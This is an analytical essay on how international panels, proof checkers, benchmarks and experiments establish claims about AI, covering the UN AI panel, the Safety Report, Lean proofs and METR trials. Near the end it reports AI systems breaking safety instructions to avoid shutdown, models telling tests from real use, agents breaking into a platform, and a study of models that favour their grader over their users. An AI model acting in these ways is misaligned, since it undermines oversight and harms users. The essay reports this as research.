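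Večkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, ran a single experiment with 10,527 people. They randomly assigned 3,488 to read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, 3,512 to read a control message, and the rest to read a longer version of the 97 percent message. Assuming that answers follow a bell curve, the last column below converts each effect into the percentage of the control group that the average reader of the 97 percent message would exceed. A value of 50 percent would mean no effect.

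| Outcome | Effect | Share of control group exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Belief that people are causing it | 0.10 | 54% |
| Worry about it | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect is much smaller when people are asked about anything other than what scientists think. For public action, the data slightly favoured no effect. Even the large effect on answers about what scientists think probably overstates how much people learned, because someone who has just read "97 percent" can repeat it without believing it.

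The longer message, which added that 88 percent of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis, did not increase belief, worry or support more than the short one did. Participants already estimated the 88 percent figure fairly accurately, so they had less to learn, but Večkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88 percent may be too low to persuade.

The participants were not typical of their countries. The researchers recruited them online, largely through social media, and 68 percent had a university degree. Before reading the message, they estimated scientific agreement at 85 percent on average, which left little room for improvement. The message might have a larger effect on people who know less. After reading it, right-leaning participants and those with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because they had started further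 from the truth.

Some researchers argue that learning of the consensus makes people more convinced of the problem, then more worried, and then more willing to support action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and found a significant effect on support through this chain. But the experimenters had randomised only who saw the message. The later links rest on correlations between people's attitudes, and a confounder such as political loyalty could make someone both worried about the climate and keen on regulation. The finding is also compatible with the 27-country experiment, which cannot rule out a small effect on support, of up to about 0.08.

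Doubt about a consensus seems to weaken people's beliefs by the same process through which perceived agreement strengthens them. *The gateway (mis)belief model* found in experiments that misinformation about climate change lowered people's estimate of scientific agreement and weakened their beliefs about the climate. The effect of a panel's announcement therefore also depends on what else its audience is reading.

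These experiments mostly corrected participants' mistaken beliefs about what scientists think. Mbeki already knew that most specialists blamed HIV for AIDS, so he would have learned nothing from such a message.

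## The panels that assess AI, and what they have agreed

Governments can already consult two international panels on what specialists think about AI. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and the other belongs to the United Nations. Both have made some blunt statements, but neither has made one about AI catastrophe as unqualified as the 1988 finding that HIV causes AIDS.

### One chair and more than 100 contributors

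The Safety Report began at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where world leaders asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI could do and the risks it posed. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), appeared in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026.

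Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, from 2026. Over 30 people wrote it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to comment on drafts. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed it. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the first edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Neither edition recommends policies.

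The nominated advisers have no veto. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report, which gave the chair the final decision on the scope, the writers and the wording. If the advisers could not agree, the chair decided, and anyone who still objected could have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say the writing team jointly had full discretion over the content and the chair was ultimately responsible for it.

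This arrangement avoids the deadlock that ruined Mbeki's panel. But it makes the report's credibility depend heavily on one person.

### Forty members and a recorded vote

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes a report every year and may not cover military AI.

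The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, but the United States demanded a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's members on February 12, 2026. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

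The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence," according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. This objection was to the UN's role, so it would have applied whatever the panel later found. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing links to Russian state institutions.

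Britain's representative voted yes and asked the panel's new members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The panel first met in March and released a preliminary report on July 1, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report did not explain how the members had resolved their differences.

### What the members put their names to

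In 1988 eight people agreed that the evidence on HIV was "scientifically conclusive," and a reader could hold each of them to that statement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) asks less of its members. Its report claims "a broad consensus among its members" but says it does not expect any member to endorse every point. It describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral," presumably an error for "unanimous."

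Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, made a stronger claim at the United Nations launch, telling reporters that the findings were "the minimum we all agree on." If that were true, the panel would not have needed its disclaimer. The discrepancy matters most for the gravest statements, such as the warning about catastrophic outcomes. The panel published no dissents and no threshold for consensus, so a reader cannot tell whether 39 members accept that warning or only 25.

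The panel also says its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. The General Assembly's resolution does not mention disagreements, so the panel seems to have taken on this duty itself. It has only partly fulfilled this duty, because the report covers disputes among outside researchers but does not identify any among the panel's 40 members.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel smoothed over its disagreements, and they want it to publish competing views and the basis for each. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so at least one of the critics wanted it to exist. The complaint is fair, because governments would learn more from a note that, say, six members rejected a particular finding than from the word "broad".

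The Safety Report commits its contributors to even less. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors differ on some points, but say they all believe that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary. The report is therefore a research review by a large and well-qualified team, and only loosely a consensus statement.

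Still, Ressa described the UN panel as 40 people from 37 countries who had never worked together, including a philosopher, economists and doctors. Loose agreement in a group like that may be better evidence than the unanimity of the 1988 committee, whose members started with the same view.

### Firm findings, hedged findings and disputes

The main statements in the two 2026 reports vary a lot in how much they commit the panels to.

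| Type of statement | Bengio and colleagues | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking |
| Firm | Models now more often distinguish tests from real use | In laboratories, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down |
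| Hedged | By 2030, progress could stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically | The gap between AI's capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes |
| Hedged | Developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons | AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood |
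| Disputed | How likely a loss of control is, and whether it is plausible at all | How much AI will raise productivity |
| Disputed | Whether new jobs will offset those lost to AI | Whether AI interfered with particular elections |

The panels' firm statements are about existing AI systems or the lack of something, and both kinds can be refuted. A single reliable method of control would disprove the UN panel's statement that none exists. Statements about what AI can do also go out of date quickly. The Safety Report's finding that AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks was outdated within months.

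The hedged statements are harder to refute. A forecast that progress might stall, continue or accelerate allows for every outcome. Charney's climate group was also unsure, but its range at least ruled out negligible warming. The UN panel's sentence about catastrophe is similarly weak because "may" doesn't specify a probability. Members could sign it whether they put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand or one in two, so their agreement is little evidence of how worried they are.

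The UN panel would have benefited from grading its claims, as the smoking and ulcer panels did. In one chapter it refers to "documented cases" in which deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) heavily influenced elections. In a later chapter it reports that some experts attribute recent cases to AI-enabled interference and others contest this, so a minister could quote either passage.

The Safety Report handles the dispute over loss of control better. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report traces the disagreement to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and whether people will deploy them where they could do harm. Experts might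 change their minds about the risk if they changed their answer to one of these questions. Someone who expects capable but obedient systems needs different evidence from someone who expects progress to stop.

The UN panel cites widely differing estimates of AI's effect on the economy. At the low end, AI adds less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters in which most of the disagreement remained even when people considered the same scenario for AI progress. They differed mainly over how labour markets would absorb the technology. An agreed forecast of AI's capabilities would therefore probably settle less of the economic argument than Bengio implied at the launch, when he told reporters that economists usually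 disagree because they have different pictures of where AI is going.

### The evidence dilemma

Both panels say they publish before the evidence is complete because of what they call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to act well, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may miss the chance to prevent the harm. Bengio and colleagues also stress that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

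The problem comes from a difference in speed. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Bengio said at the launch that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes one or two years. If the trend holds for one year, the length of those tasks grows by a factor of between

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8.

Over two years, the factor is about 11 to 64. By the time economists publish a result about workers using one generation of AI, employers may have bought far more capable systems.

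AIDS researchers also had to advise governments before they knew everything, but they were studying the same virus throughout, so each year of following the San Francisco men added to what they knew about it. A careful study of an AI model may reveal little about its successor, so a panel that waits is less likely to reach a conclusive answer and more likely to end up describing obsolete systems.

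This is a good argument for publishing early and often, as the UN panel did. Ressa said the members wrote their report in about a month and a half. The next annual report is due to inform a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

But the dilemma doesn't justify sounding more certain than the evidence allows, as the World Health Organization did when it declared that COVID-19 was not airborne. Nor can a government tell from the dilemma which mistake would be worse. At the launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres drew the lesson "do not wait." That may be right, depending on what a measure would cost and whether the government could reverse it.

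The UN panel sometimes recommends policy, even though Bengio said it makes no recommendations because facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences. Its report declares that the "most urgent governance shift" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. A government that dislikes this recommendation has an excuse to distrust the factual findings that appear alongside it.

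### Did governments choose the answer?

Governments appointed the UN panel's members, and Tucker and colleagues doubt that the panel's independence from those governments is secure. They point out that the panel must also finish its reports in time for a political meeting whose date it does not control. South Africa is a warning, since Mbeki's government largely determined its panel's conclusions by choosing the members.

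The UN procedure makes it harder for a single government to pack the panel. Guterres reported in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, whom two UN agencies and the UN's digital office had reviewed. The General Assembly then voted on his list as a whole.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, defended some government involvement. He argued that states ignore scientific bodies they consider unresponsive, but that too much state control damages those bodies' scientific credibility. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which Tucker and colleagues regard as that panel's most serious independence problem. The AI panel's founding resolution does not require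 any such approval.

Oweke worries more about the missing rules. Governments could not agree on detailed procedures, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules. He also notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and that the briefs the panel may issue between annual reports get less scientific scrutiny.

The selection rules balance regions and sexes but not scientific opinions, so a panel could meet every requirement and still contain almost nobody who thinks fears of losing control of AI are baseless, or almost nobody who shares them. If the members had stated their views on the main disputes before they started, readers could have judged how much weight to give their later agreement.

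### Bengio's two chairs

Bengio, who has a leading role in both bodies, is well known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they do not question anyone's integrity. They want the panel to explain how it chose its priorities.

The reports themselves give some reassurance. The UN panel also covers children's safety, neglected languages, jobs and farming at length. The Safety Report, over which Bengio has more control, includes two things that a chair who wanted to frighten governments would probably have left out: the case against expecting catastrophe, and a statement that current systems could not cause a loss of control.

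His double role means the two reports are not independent. At least four other members of the UN panel have contributed to the Safety Report: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The UN report also cites the Safety Report for several claims, including the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two bodies therefore counts as somewhat more than one opinion but well short of two. The same was true of the two statements on HIV that Howard Temin signed in 1988.

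### A definition without people

The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio objects to the UN panel's definition of AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act." In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives." Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's wording leaves out the developers who decide what a system is for, and that laws based on the report could leave them out too. He also suspects that Bengio's concern with autonomous systems influenced the definition, and thinks warnings about such systems work as advertising for AI companies.

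Salvaggio is right that the definition in the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI should mention developers. A legislator who copied it would have a poor basis for assigning liability. But the rest of the report discusses developers at length. It states that private firms produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It also attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval. Adding developers to the definition would improve the report without changing its findings about what AI does.

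### Evidence that companies choose to share

The two panels assess systems owned by AI companies, which know far more about them than anyone else does. The 1988 committee did not have this problem, because nobody owned HIV and any competent laboratory with blood samples could look for it. The UN panel writes that government experts mostly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share." Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than they release and rarely disclose much about their training data.

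Tucker and colleagues accuse the UN panel of inconsistency for criticising developers' self-assessments while relying on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimate of how fast task lengths are doubling. The accusation is only partly fair, because the doubling estimate comes from METR, an outside evaluator, and the benchmark charts draw on Epoch AI, a research group. Both, however, can test only the models that companies make available.

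The objection is stronger where the panel repeats a company's own results, as in its discussion of Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws. Some of that evidence is easier for outsiders to check, including the fixes Mozilla made to its Firefox browser with the model's help. The panel could have stated whether the evidence for each important claim came from a developer, a customer or an independent tester. Readers could then have given less weight to claims that companies had an interest in making.

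Missing data can bias a panel in either direction. To attract investors, a company might exaggerate what its model can do, or it might say nothing about a dangerous behaviour it discovered in private. A panel that sees only what the company releases cannot tell how large either error is.

### The government that stayed out

The United States backed the 2025 Safety Report but declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed. It also voted against the UN panel, so neither the report nor the panel now has the support of the government with the most power over frontier AI. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. In 2025 its institutions produced 59 notable models, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else.

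The US government's rejection of the UN panel does little harm to the science. Two Americans sit on the panel, researchers from Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to write the Safety Report, and the main American companies reviewed it. But the rejection could do great harm to any political settlement. Ressa said the UN report avoids prescribing policy so that it is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila." More careful wording will not win over the US government, which objects to the panel's existence and rejected it before the panel had written anything.

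### Other ways to reach agreement

Several researchers have suggested better procedures. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended letting an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the annual report, and approve the report by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Both rules would have shown readers how much agreement there was on the text. The proposal would also have let the council amend the wording to encourage political support, which risks the kind of bargaining that has troubled the climate panel.

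Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the Safety Report, proposed in 2025 that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, should organise scientific consensus on AI policy, with the climate panel as a model. He argued that existing bodies gather and summarise evidence, but no institution is responsible for getting researchers to agree on what that evidence shows. The disclaimers in both 2026 reports support his argument.

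NeurIPS could consult thousands of researchers whom no government had chosen, so it might measure opinion in the field as well as the Durban Declaration did for AIDS. The main disadvantage is that many of these researchers work for AI companies or hope to. Most also specialise in something other than safety, so their opinion on loss of control may be no better informed than a heart surgeon's opinion on HIV.

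The Singapore Consensus had a more modest aim. It grew out of a conference in April 2025 where researchers from universities, companies and government institutes, including Americans and Chinese, discussed which safety problems most needed work. They grouped these into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems after release. They didn't have to agree on how large the risk was, because a researcher who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can still want better tests, even if only to show that the risk is low.

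That makes the Singapore Consensus poor evidence about the danger, but the research it calls for could produce better evidence. Similarly, Duesberg and Makgoba helped to design the South African study of HIV tests.

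## Claims about what AI can do: tests, proofs and outside checks

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read through, but specialists certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge had released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so they did not need a panel to weigh opinions.

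Few claims about AI's abilities are this easy to check, and even here the computer needed some help from people.

### What the computer could check

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions. The code had to compile without errors, and dozens of people reported that it did. The theorem it proved had to match the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent programs confirmed the match. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages had to accept the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Mathlib's version also had to state the hypothesis correctly, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.

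Sutherland (2026) posted results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* within hours of the release. The other people who compiled the code got identical files. Their tests matter because Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude helped to write the proof.

Only the condition about the statement depends on human judgement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, gives an example of how it can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A programmer might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers." The statement would compile and look right, but it would be false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

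Lean would reject any proof of that statement. It is more dangerous to state something true but easier than the intended theorem, because Lean would accept a correct proof of it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 results, or 13 percent, does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

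The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement was already in the library. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean that autumn, but that result depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to relying on machines in this way at all. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and absorbing its proof, and that large numbers of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires. They are probably right about the attention, but their objection is mainly about understanding. It gives no reason to think that a theorem which passed all four of these checks is false.

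The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not how much of the proof Claude found and how much Alpöge did, which matters for a claim about AI. Outsiders have to rely on Alpöge's account or on records that Anthropic holds to learn that.

### Five physicists and a theorem that was too weak

A panel was more useful in the case of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. They had relied on it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026. It addressed half of a problem that carries a $1 million prize. The other half, showing that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, remained open.

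According to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI arranged for a committee of five outside experts to verify and explain the proof, check whether it credited earlier work, and decide how to release it. Its chair, David Gross, had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem.

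Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but experts had to judge the harder question of "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." At first it was not quite, because OpenAI's test theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

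They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. No proof checker could have detected this, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas. The missing credit also affects what the result shows about AI, because if people had already supplied much of the construction, the model was less original than readers of the announcement would have thought.

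In 1988 the Institute of Medicine's committee endorsed a conclusion its members already held, that HIV causes AIDS. The five people who accepted the proof found a real defect in the test and repaired it, so their acceptance is much stronger evidence than the committee's endorsement. OpenAI had approached them, which might have made them lenient, but their published criticisms suggest otherwise.

They handled the material less well. They withheld the proof while they checked it, and mathematicians complained for weeks (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). On November 25 the committee still thought a short delay was valuable, but it accepted that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. It released everything else OpenAI had sent, marked as unassessed. This was the right decision, because other specialists can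 look for mistakes in a proof only if they have it, and a label is enough to warn them that nobody has vouched for it yet.

### When the answer key is wrong

Most claims about AI's abilities rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. A good benchmark uses questions that have never appeared online, because a model may have memorised any that have. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague asked other physicists for unpublished results that would each take a leading specialist about a day to work out.

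Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the best models solved about 60 percent of the problems in preliminary results that Raju presented in September. By the time the full set of 50 was ready, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 percent. The physicists gave Astra their own solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Its output attributed some of the errors to their solutions. After they rechecked, Astra's score rose to 49 out of 50, according to 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). That implies that roughly a tenth of the experts' answers had been wrong or unclear.

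Other physics benchmarks had the same problem on a larger scale. In the summer of 2026 the leading models still scored 32 percent on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, and 47 percent on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists at Yale then audited the marking. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that the evaluations were broken and that models were close to the top of what leading benchmarks could measure. A panel that had quoted the published scores would have told governments that AI got at least half of advanced physics problems wrong.

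Experts can correct an answer key, and a panel could usefully commission such audits before it quotes a score. Judging what a corrected score implies about real work is harder. Sous, who thinks the models are very capable, still finds that in a long project they drift, forget earlier results and often struggle to see what to do next. A benchmark question leaves out most of this because someone has already decided what to calculate. Raju does not plan a second edition of his test. Beyond well-defined calculations there are only open research problems, which have no answer key.

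Combining many benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index, still does not show how useful a model will be at work. If the best score on such a scale has been rising by 15 points a year, a new model that beats the record by five points represents four months of progress at that pace. But an employer cannot convert five points into hours saved, and two models with the same score may be good at different jobs.

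### Does AI make skilled people faster?

The direct way to find out whether AI helps people work is to run an experiment. The best-known one is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published in July 2025 by METR, an evaluator that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI.

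The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had typically taken 19 percent longer with AI than without it.

The size of the slowdown was uncertain, since the data were compatible with anything from 2 to 39 percent, and the result applied to early-2025 tools and to experts working on familiar code. The programmers' mistaken impressions matter more for a panel, because much of what companies and governments hear about AI and productivity comes from people's own estimates. A survey of these programmers would have reported a speedup.

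METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first study now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so the true benefit was probably larger. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

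This is frustrating, because a randomised trial is the kind of evidence the 1988 AIDS committee lacked and would have wanted. The trial worked when AI's usefulness was in doubt and became harder to run as AI improved. The tools of late 2026 are far better than those METR tested, so neither result is a good guide to them.

Whether AI speeds up AI research is a harder question still. A company can report how much of its code AI writes, but research also involves choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If programming takes up a share f of a project and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

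1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s).

Suppose programming is 40 percent of the work on a project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole project then goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time at all, the project would go less than 1.7 times as fast. AI may also speed up the other parts, and a panel would need to know by how much. To find out, it would need records that the companies have and outsiders mostly lack.

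### The panel that was to recognise AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of work. A great deal of money depends on whether OpenAI has reached it. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had done so, according to Fortune (2025). That month, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI.

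According to OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if the panel verified AGI and Microsoft if it did not, which is a good reason to want a neutral judge. But the announcement did not name the panel's members, define AGI or explain how the experts would decide.

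The definition of AGI could easily have determined the verdict. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects several versions. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial test: OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Fortune's version covers only cognitive tasks and requires AI to do them at least as well as a person.

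A model that does office work as well as office workers but cannot lay bricks or nurse a patient would meet Fortune's definition. It might not meet the charter's, which does not exclude physical work and requires better than human performance. To apply the financial test, the companies would have needed accountants rather than AI researchers.

When two companies use different definitions, experts can apply either one, but they cannot discover which the companies should have used. The CDC avoided this problem by defining AIDS before anyone knew its cause, so later researchers were arguing about the same patients.

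The panel lost its purpose within six months. OpenAI (2026) announced that, under an amended agreement in April 2026, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," subject to a cap. The announcement does not mention the panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

Just over four months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in a contract. OpenAI did not formally declare that it had reached AGI. Australian specialists disputed Brockman's claim in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), but without an agreed definition of AGI, neither side could show that the other was wrong.

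### Three statements from February 2026

Bengio and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026, using evidence up to December 2025. Three of its statements about what AI could do show how well such findings last.

One claim was that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. If the length of those tasks had doubled every four to seven months, it would have reached about 1.6 to 4 hours by December 2026. By then the leading models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic had also used AI to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Writing proofs in Lean is an unusually favourable kind of programming for AI, because the AI can use the computer to check every step for mistakes.

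Bengio and colleagues also wrote that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. This was still true in late 2026, but it understated what AI could do in mathematics. A minister who read it would have thought AI was about as capable as a brilliant teenager, when it was helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

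The third statement was that nobody had reported a cyberattack that AI carried out entirely on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that in September the model became OpenAI's first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserved that label for abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

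All three statements were reasonable when Bengio and colleagues made them, but within a year all three understated AI's abilities. The first two, about what AI can do, remained true as minimums, but the third, about what AI had not yet done, became misleading. A panel should be most careful with statements of that last kind, because governments may treat them as reassurance long after the evidence is out of date.

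The most important example is the same report's finding that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. "Current" meant the models of 2025, so nobody should apply the finding to the models of late 2026 without new tests. The panel could make this mistake less likely by putting a date and the names of the tested models in the sentence that states the finding, so that a minister's staff would have to copy them when quoting it.

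### Models that stay inside the companies

Even a statement with a date on it may be wrong on the day a panel publishes it, because the panel may never have seen the strongest models. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model produced the Yang–Mills proof, according to 字母榜.

The five physicists could check that proof without access to the model. This kind of check works whenever a company wants to show that its AI can do something and the result can be verified on its own, as a proof or a working program can. But testers need the model itself to find out how often it fails, how much help it had, or what it can do that the company would rather not disclose.

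Governments do not guarantee the international panels access to unreleased models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that review of a model before release is voluntary in the United States and that Europe has no check before release. Microsoft, which had paid more than $13 billion for its stake in OpenAI, had an agreement in October 2025 that gave it rights to OpenAI's research, including models meant only for internal use. The panels have no comparable right, so when they report that AI cannot yet do something, they can vouch only for the models that companies have let outsiders test.

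## Evidence that AI systems misbehave: experiments and incidents

A test can show that an AI system is able to break into a computer, but claims about misbehaviour also concern why it would do so. Many of these claims are too vague for a panel to judge, but some are precise enough, such as the claim that current training can lead models to seek their grader's approval against the wishes of users or developers.

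Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated process called the grader scores its work, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring work becomes more common. Developers want the score to reflect good work, and as long as it does, a model that aims at good work and a model that aims at the score will produce the same answers, so nobody can tell them apart from their answers. Epidemiologists in San Francisco had a similar problem separating the effects of HIV from those of having many sexual partners, because the men with HIV also tended to have had more partners.

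### Opposite documents for identical copies

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy tended to use the marks preferred by the grader in its documents, the model was following the grader.

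The style of quotation marks doesn't affect how the code runs, so the copies had no practical reason to choose differently. The researchers put the preferences into training documents rather than each task's instructions, because models can recognise preferences in instructions as a test. In one transcript, a model picked the users' style on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

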